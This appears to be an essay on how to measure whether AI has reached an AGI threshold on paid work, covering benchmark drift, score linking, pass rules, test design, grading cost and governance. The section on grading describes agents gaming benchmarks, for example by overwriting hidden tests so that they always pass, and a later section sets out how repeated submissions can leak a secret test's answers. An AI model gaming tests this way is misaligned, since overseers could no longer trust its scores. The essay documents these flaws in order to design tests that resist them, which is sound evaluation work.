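GDPval's tasks are already going out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them assume a date that has now passed, which would be about 11 of the 220 public tasks. A model that would have lost all 11 comparisons in 2025 but wins them in 2028 by looking up what happened would score five points higher without being any better. Other tasks get harder as their web sources disappear. Over half the tasks involve research on the live web, and when Brand and Burnham tested the links in the public tasks, two tasks already had sources that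 no longer worked.

A grader can also become less accurate when it scores newer models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the strictness of an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index until it matched human graders overall on four models. The judge later gave GPT-5.5, a newer model, almost three times the score that human graders did. Judging a project properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI still does badly. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude.

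Human graders may become stricter or more lenient toward AI work over time. By 2028, someone who sees polished AI slides every day may be harder to impress, or may have come to prefer that style.

Old tests also stop distinguishing between models. Zhu cites a review of 60 benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks saturated more often.

### Which people to compare with

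The human baseline is also changing, because many professionals now use AI. Suppose a task takes an accountant ten hours alone and four hours with AI. A model that can do it would be credited with a ten-hour or a four-hour task, depending on whether the testers timed the accountant working alone or with AI.

The problem is worse for a win-or-tie rate. A professional who has the same AI can hand in its answer, and would change it only to improve it. The AI could often tie with such people but would rarely beat them, however good it became. A threshold that requires AI to outperform people therefore has to compare it with people working without it.

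GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid part of this problem because they store the professionals' finished work, so testers can compare new and old models against the same files. But new tasks need new human work, and testers will find it harder each year to recruit professionals who still work without AI, or to be sure that they have done so. The stored work also becomes outdated, much as a base-year basket does.

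### Linking one edition to the next

Testers can't avoid writing new tasks, so they need a way to convert scores between editions. Item response theory was developed for this kind of problem in education, where students sit different exams of unequal difficulty, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

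Suppose every task in a 2025 edition has difficulty 0. A threshold of 50% then requires an ability of 0. For 2028 the testers write new tasks but also repeat some of the old ones, called anchor tasks, which they have kept secret. A 2028 model gets 73% of the anchor tasks right, so its ability is 1. It gets 50% of the new tasks right, so their difficulty must also be 1. A model that only just met the 2025 threshold would score 27% on the new tasks, so 27% is the equivalent threshold. If the testers had kept the threshold at 50%, they would have unintentionally made the definition stricter.

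The anchor tasks limit how accurate the conversion can be. With 40 anchor tasks and a single model, chance error in the anchor score alone could plausibly put the converted threshold anywhere from 16% to 43%. Testing more models on both sets of tasks would narrow that range.

A leak does more damage. Suppose the 2028 model has seen the anchor tasks and gets 88% of them right. The formula now gives it an ability of 2 and, because it scores 50% on the new tasks, gives those tasks a difficulty of 2. The converted threshold falls to 12%. This mistake benefits every model, including those that never saw a leaked task. A model with an ability of −1, which would have scored 27% in 2025, now passes.

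Rerunning old models is a good safeguard because a model whose training ended in 2025 can't have learned from a leak in 2027, as long as testers keep it from finding the answers online. If a model with an ability of 0 scores 27% on the new tasks, the testers know that the 12% figure is wrong. An old model can also reveal changes in the test conditions. If it scored 50% in 2025 and scores 56% on the same tasks three years later, the cause must be the scaffold, the web, the graders or luck, because the model hasn't improved. Testers could check the graders separately by slipping work from 2025 into a new batch to see whether the verdicts change.

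The Center for AI Safety could use this method to estimate how much its improved scaffold contributed to the Remote Labor Index's rise from 4.2% to 15.8%. Its July chart shows new models with the new scaffold beside old models with old ones. Rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 with the new scaffold would help separate the scaffold's effect from that of the newer models.

Old models don't always remain available, though. When METR updated its time-horizon test in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer public, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Testers could store copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they would need the developers' help with other models.

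### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a working example of linked tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the models that have taken several of them provide the links. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, adds a slope to the basic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

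The slope determines how long a benchmark remains useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's, and the last two follow from the formula:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
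| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |
| 175 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating a model that scores 140 on Epoch AI's index from one that scores 150, but it can barely distinguish 170 from 175. The index can still compare models at that level by using benchmarks that are harder or whose scores rise more gradually with capability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so that uninformative results don't determine its place.

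A threshold of, say, 180 on the ECI would probably keep its meaning for longer than one on any single benchmark. But Epoch AI updates the data periodically, which can change old models' scores, so a definition would have to name a version of the index. Leaks would still matter, although a leak from any one benchmark would have less effect because the index combines 41.

The larger problem is that a score of 180 wouldn't show whether AI matches a professional, because Epoch AI fits the index only to models' scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to add people to the scale, but notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so a single order of difficulty doesn't suit both. How much capability a point represents also depends on modelling assumptions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where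 going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The index is therefore better suited to checking whether another test has drifted than to defining AGI.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. A threshold of eight hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, whichever models exist. But METR needs tasks long enough to challenge the best models, and needs to know how long people take to do them.

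METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how changing a test's tasks can change its results. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers could see how much they differed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5 would have missed a three-hour threshold on the old set and passed it on the new one. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

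The new edition had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that such estimates are often wrong, and that 80% fall within a factor of four of the true time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

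By early 2026 the best models were solving most of the long tasks, and the results had become very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the changed results were better than the real ones, because the fitted curve became steeper.

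Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, reduced the estimate to just over seven hours. The drop could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR thinks the scores were legitimate and that a few tasks had a large influence on the estimate. Whether the model met a ten-hour threshold would have depended on which of these reasonable analyses METR chose.

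In May, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models may take longer to reach top scores on tasks like this, but software can't check the answers, so testers have to rely on human judgement and on graders whose standards may change.

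These problems affect the level of the time horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threshold depends on the level, but growth has been so fast that an error of this size would not change the crossing date much. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2023, the date would shift by about five months.

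A time horizon is also a poor fit for paid work in general. It depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer, and the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index. The pattern is imperfect even for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

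### When to call a threshold crossed

Even a test that never changed would have chance error. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects. If these were a random sample from a large pool of projects, the 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240) ≈ 0.062

or about six points either way, so the model's success rate across the whole pool would plausibly be between 35% and 48%. The projects are not a random sample, though, and the margin doesn't cover any error from the way the researchers chose them. Many test-writers don't report even the chance error. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

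Suppose the threshold is 50%. The simplest rule is to accept the first score that reaches it, which takes 120 of 240 projects. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 50%, which takes 136. Another is to require three passes in a row, each on 240 fresh projects. The table gives the approximate chance that each rule would declare the threshold crossed, assuming random samples:

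| Rule | True success rate 48% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 50% | 29% | 95% | over 99% |
| Lower end of the interval above 50% | 0.4% | 32% | 87% |
| Three scores of at least 50% | 2% | 85% | over 99% |

A single score is too easy to reach by luck. If a developer could try five times on fresh projects, a model with a true rate of 48% would have an 82% chance of passing at least once. The lower-bound rule almost never passes such a model, but it fails a model with a true rate of 55% about two times in three.

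Three passes do well on both counts, largely because they use three times as many projects. If testers put all 720 projects into one test and applied the lower-bound rule, the 55% model would pass 76% of the time and the 48% model about 0.1%. Using three separate tests also makes an unusually lenient panel of graders or a fault in one edition less likely to decide the result. Repeating the same 240 projects would help much less, since a model that was lucky in the choice of projects would be lucky each time.

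Requiring three passes delays the result. With a new edition every three months, the third pass would come six months after the first. A government preparing for job losses might reasonably act on the first pass, because starting to plan a few months early does little harm. Three would be better for a contract that ties payments to AGI, as Microsoft and OpenAI's did. In either case, the parties should choose the rule before testing starts and count the failed attempts.

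## What would a test that resists gaming look like, and who should run it?

Fixing the rule for success in advance would block only some kinds of gaming. A test designed to resist the others as well could work like this:

1. Publish the threshold and the weights.
2. Set up a random draw from a register of real work.
3. Freeze the model, and only then collect the tasks.
4. Use each task once.
5. Have professionals do the same tasks under the same conditions.
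6. Grade the work blind, with planted checks.
7. Limit the number of attempts.
8. Publish every result.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each include some of these steps, but neither includes all of them.

### Before anyone sees a task

Publishing the threshold and weights before the test stops a company from picking a favourable reading of "most economically valuable work" once it knows the scores. Publishing them takes almost no effort, but the parties first have to settle arguments that a vague definition lets them avoid. They could still settle these arguments badly, for example by agreeing on a threshold that ignores manual work.

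A random draw stops designers from filling a test with work that suits AI or work made unusually hard for it. Official statistics list kinds of task rather than actual pieces of work, so testers would have to build their own register to draw from. They could recruit a panel of employers, pick workers with a probability proportional to their pay, and take whatever each one was doing at a random moment in the working week. That would weight the sample by wages without anyone having to define the boundaries between kinds of task. But much of this work would contain personal data or trade secrets. If banks refused to take part and advertising agencies agreed, the sample would no longer represent the economy. Recruiting employers and removing confidential details could easily cost more than the grading.

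Freezing the model before collecting the tasks prevents most contamination, because a model can't have trained on a price quote written after it was frozen. The scaffold and budget have to be frozen too, and testers need to be able to confirm that the developer's servers are running the frozen version. Developers can still train on similar work beforehand, but if the tasks are sampled from the whole economy, they would have to prepare for all of it. Collecting tasks after the freeze also takes time, so a better model may be on sale by the time the result is published.

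### Doing and grading the work

Testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so a task stops being secret the first time a model attempts it. Using each task only once makes this exposure harmless for all but the small set of anchor tasks.

If professionals do the same tasks as the AI, the developer can't choose the human baseline afterwards, as OpenAI could with GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. The professionals should get the same request, files, deadline and chance to ask questions as the AI. Testers would have to supervise them to make sure they didn't use AI. Even then, the comparison might favor the AI, because a professional hired for a day knows less about the employer than the person who normally does the job.

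Blind grading makes it harder for graders to favour one side, but it doesn't show whether they notice mistakes. Automatic grading can miss them too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of AI agents. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because the right outcome for those tasks was to change nothing. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving anything. Hua and colleagues found a similar weakness in APEX-SWE, where a script passed all 14 tests without ever opening the ticketing system it was supposed to archive.

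Testers can check the grading by planting work of known quality. An empty submission should fail, and so should an attractive price quote with the wrong total. They can also plant pairs in which both pieces come from professionals, to measure how often one professional wins or ties against another. An AI has to exceed that rate to outperform people. Graders can still recognise an AI's style, and each planted check adds to the cost.

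Hua and colleagues also propose a one-page record for tests of knowledge work. It states what kind of work a task represents, under what conditions the AI does it, what the work must leave for the next person, and which parts of that the score checks. In one public GDPval task, the AI must create a risk assessment tool for reviewing grant applications. The request requires the tool to suit every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide doesn't check this. Filling in the record before the test would have revealed the gap.

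### What the grading would cost

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a *GDPval* task for the first time, which was worth $86 at typical wages for their occupations. The first-time figure applies here, rather than the average of over an hour for all comparisons, because every task would be new to its graders.

For a test with 240 tasks and three graders per task, the 720 comparisons would take about 1,300 hours and cost $62,000. GDPval puts the cost of a professional's own work at $361 per task, which adds $87,000. One edition would cost about $149,000 per model, and three editions about $450,000, excluding the register, the planted checks and the computing. OpenAI also says its wage figures probably understate what such experienced people earn. A university group might struggle to pay this much, but it is very little compared with the sums that contracts have tied to AGI.

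Many of the technical precautions are already practical. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist covering whether a task requires the ability being tested, whether the score reflects success, and whether the designers report the test's weaknesses. Seven of the ten tests they assessed had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the scoring, and all ten fell short on reporting. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The researchers hide the test data from the agent and use two other agents, one to compute the score and one to inspect each run for gaming. They name the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

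### Why repeated scoring leaks a secret test

Limiting the number of attempts and publishing every result stops a developer from reporting only its luckiest version. A developer can still practice privately on an imitation of the test, and one that fears failing publicly may refuse to enter.

Another reason to limit attempts is that a developer can learn the answers to a secret test from its scores alone. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions that it can't read, a developer could submit 100 lists of random answers and keep the ones that score above 50%. For each question, it would then take the majority answer among the lists it kept. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting list should score about 57%, or about 64% if the developer starts with 400 random lists. The developer would still get only 50% on new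 questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse this attack and show that the inflation grows roughly as

√(k / n)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. No serious AI company would submit random answers. But a company that keeps every small change that raises its score, and drops every change that lowers it, is doing something similar without meaning to cheat.

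Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the best so far is 48% and the margin is two points, a submission that scores 49% gets the answer "48%", and so does one that scores 45%. The developer can't tell them apart, so it can't collect small lucky gains. The worst-case error now grows only as

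(log k / n)^(1/3)

When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, √k grows tenfold, but the cube root of log k grows by only 26%.

The Ladder also seems to do little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little inflation to begin with, so the result doesn't show that the Ladder prevents inflated scores. The evidence for that comes from their proofs and from a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, in which Kaggle's usual method gave badly inflated scores and the Ladder's error stayed small.

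A developer could get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 240 tasks and ten submissions, the formula gives an error bound of 21 percentage points, before multiplying by an unstated constant. New tasks therefore protect a test of paid work much better. The Ladder suits large tests that software can grade, where replacing thousands of questions for every attempt would be impractical. It withholds some scores while the test is in use, but testers could publish them after retiring the questions.

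### A judge who invents the test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which has no fixed set of tasks. A judge designs several days of work, which an AI or a skilled professional does on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. For example, the judge might train the test subject as a call centre operator, then give feedback as they take calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

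Neither the AI nor the human learns in advance what the work will be, so a developer has no test set to tune its model to. The AI must also learn a job, deal with people and respond to criticism, all of which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. Unlike in the original Turing test, the AI gains nothing by pretending to be human. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on that test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

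Nobody can repeat the test exactly, which is its weakness. One judge might choose call centre work and another tax planning, and the same AI could pass one and fail the other. If judges picked jobs at random, an AI that could do only 30% of jobs would pass about 30% of single trials. Estimating the share of jobs it can do to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 trials. If each trial took three days of a judge's time and three days of a professional's, all 100 would take 600 working days. Judges could also be lenient, or choose jobs they expected an AI to fail.

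Some of the eight steps would improve Ng's test. Testers could draw the occupations and the judges at random, leave each judge free to design the work, and record the sessions so that others could grade them blind. The test would then be difficult to prepare for, although its results would still be hard to compare with those from three years earlier. It may be most useful as a check on a cheaper test. If an AI scored 80% on a standard test and then failed most of the jobs that judges invented, the standard test would probably be too narrow or too familiar to the AI.

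### Work that is cheap to measure

Even a well-run test has to leave out work that nobody can grade in time. This matters more than it may seem, because AI may be best at exactly the work that is easy to grade. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that "any task that can be reduced to a metric can be industrialized", however prestigious or complicated the work used to be. Once software can score a task cheaply, a developer can have a model attempt it thousands of times and reinforce whatever scored well. The paper models the cost of checking a task as

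w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet.

Test designers understandably prefer work with a short t. The Remote Labor Index left out projects such as improving a website's search ranking, and Agents' Last Exam requires results that software can check. If the paper's argument is right, these choices raise scores without anyone gaming the test. Writing the test could make the problem worse, because it gives developers a new way to measure the work. The paper describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements. Experts who write test tasks and explain their verdicts produce similar data.

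The paper is a theoretical model and doesn't estimate how large this effect is for any existing test. Skills that an AI learns on measurable work may also carry over to other work. But testers can at least avoid hiding the problem. Suppose they draw 100 tasks, can grade only 60 in time, and the AI passes 48. If they drop the other 40, they will report a score of 80%. If they keep them, they can say only that the AI can do between 48% and 88% of the work, which doesn't establish whether it has reached a 50% threshold. Reporting the range is less satisfying but more honest, and they could narrow it as outcomes become known.

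AI graders would be cheaper, but they don't solve this problem. According to the paper, an AI and the AI checking it can share the same blind spots, so their agreement may create false confidence.

### Who should run it

The candidates differ in what they can see, what they know and what they stand to gain:

| Who runs the test | Access to the model | Expertise | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
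| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but has to hire people who know the work | Gains from a high score, and sometimes from a contract |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the developer allows | Can recruit many professionals | May want more business from the developer |
| Independent institute | Usually whatever the developer allows | Strong on testing, weaker on most occupations | May depend on developers for access or money |
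| Government | Can require it by law | Varies widely | May want to help national companies or avoid awkward news |
| Expert panel | Whatever the contract provides | Depends on its members | Depends on who appoints and pays them |

Developers have the best access to their systems and the clearest conflict of interest. That conflict doesn't make a result false, as Aguilera Briones points out, but it is a reason for outsiders to check. The governance audit in the DAF-AGI framework therefore records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal, and who can change the definition and what they must disclose.

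Applying the audit to the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements shows how unstable they were. Public reports suggest that at first OpenAI alone would have decided whether AGI existed. The 2025 agreement added an expert panel, and the 2026 terms removed most of what depended on that decision. The two companies could renegotiate as parties to the contract. Aguilera Briones points out that a country relying on the same definition would have had no say in the changes.

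When a law depends on the result, governments have a stronger claim to decide it. They can also compel a developer to cooperate. But Aguilera Briones warns that moving control from a foreign company to an unaccountable ministry at home only changes who can abuse it. Most countries will probably use tests written elsewhere, but they can still employ people who can check those tests and reject bad revisions, which is far cheaper than building AI.

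### The FrontierMath dispute

An independent organisation can also have a conflict of interest if a developer pays for its test. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems it had created. Leading models had solved less than 2% of the problems when OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its new model, o3. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025) and that Epoch AI had been unable to say so until o3 was unveiled.

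According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. Many of the mathematicians who contributed didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them, since the contract allowed it to say that an AI company was the sponsor.

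None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that raised the complaint, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems.

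But a verbal promise is weak protection for a test that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without training on the problems, because it could check new versions of its models against them whenever it liked, while its competitors could not. The 50 held-out problems were a sensible but small safeguard. If o3 had scored 25% on them, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 13% to 37%, which is narrow enough to rule out a true score of 2% but too wide to detect moderate inflation.

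Developers will probably have to pay for some testing, because few others can afford it. They could pay through a common fund whose terms are public from the start, and have no say over who writes or grades the tasks. Dividing the work would also help. A legislature or the parties to a contract could set the threshold, an institute could draw the tasks, and a separate group could hire the graders. A developer would then have to influence several organisations to change the result.

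### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to game, but it also makes the test's mistakes harder to find. Zhu and colleagues found flaws in SWE-Lancer and τ-bench because they could inspect those tests. Hua and colleagues could review only the public tasks in APEX-SWE, and had to use a copy from another website because the official source no longer offered them in October 2026. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a test's data and scoring software while also protecting the test from contamination, which is difficult if the same tasks must be used for years.

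Using each task once largely removes this conflict. Testers can keep the tasks secret until the models have finished, then publish them with the models' work, the professionals' work and the graders' verdicts. Before the test, they could show the tasks to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Some material would have to stay private because it came from real clients, but the auditor could still examine it.

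Whoever runs the test should publish the result before it takes effect. Suppose an AI passes 130 of 240 tasks, or 54%, against a threshold of 50%. Outsiders then discover that the graders overlooked serious errors in 12 of the tasks it passed. The corrected score is 118 out of 240, or 49%, which is below the threshold. If a contract had already ended one company's payments to another because of the first score, the parties would be arguing over how to reverse that. An appeal period of a month or two would let them correct the score before any payments ended.
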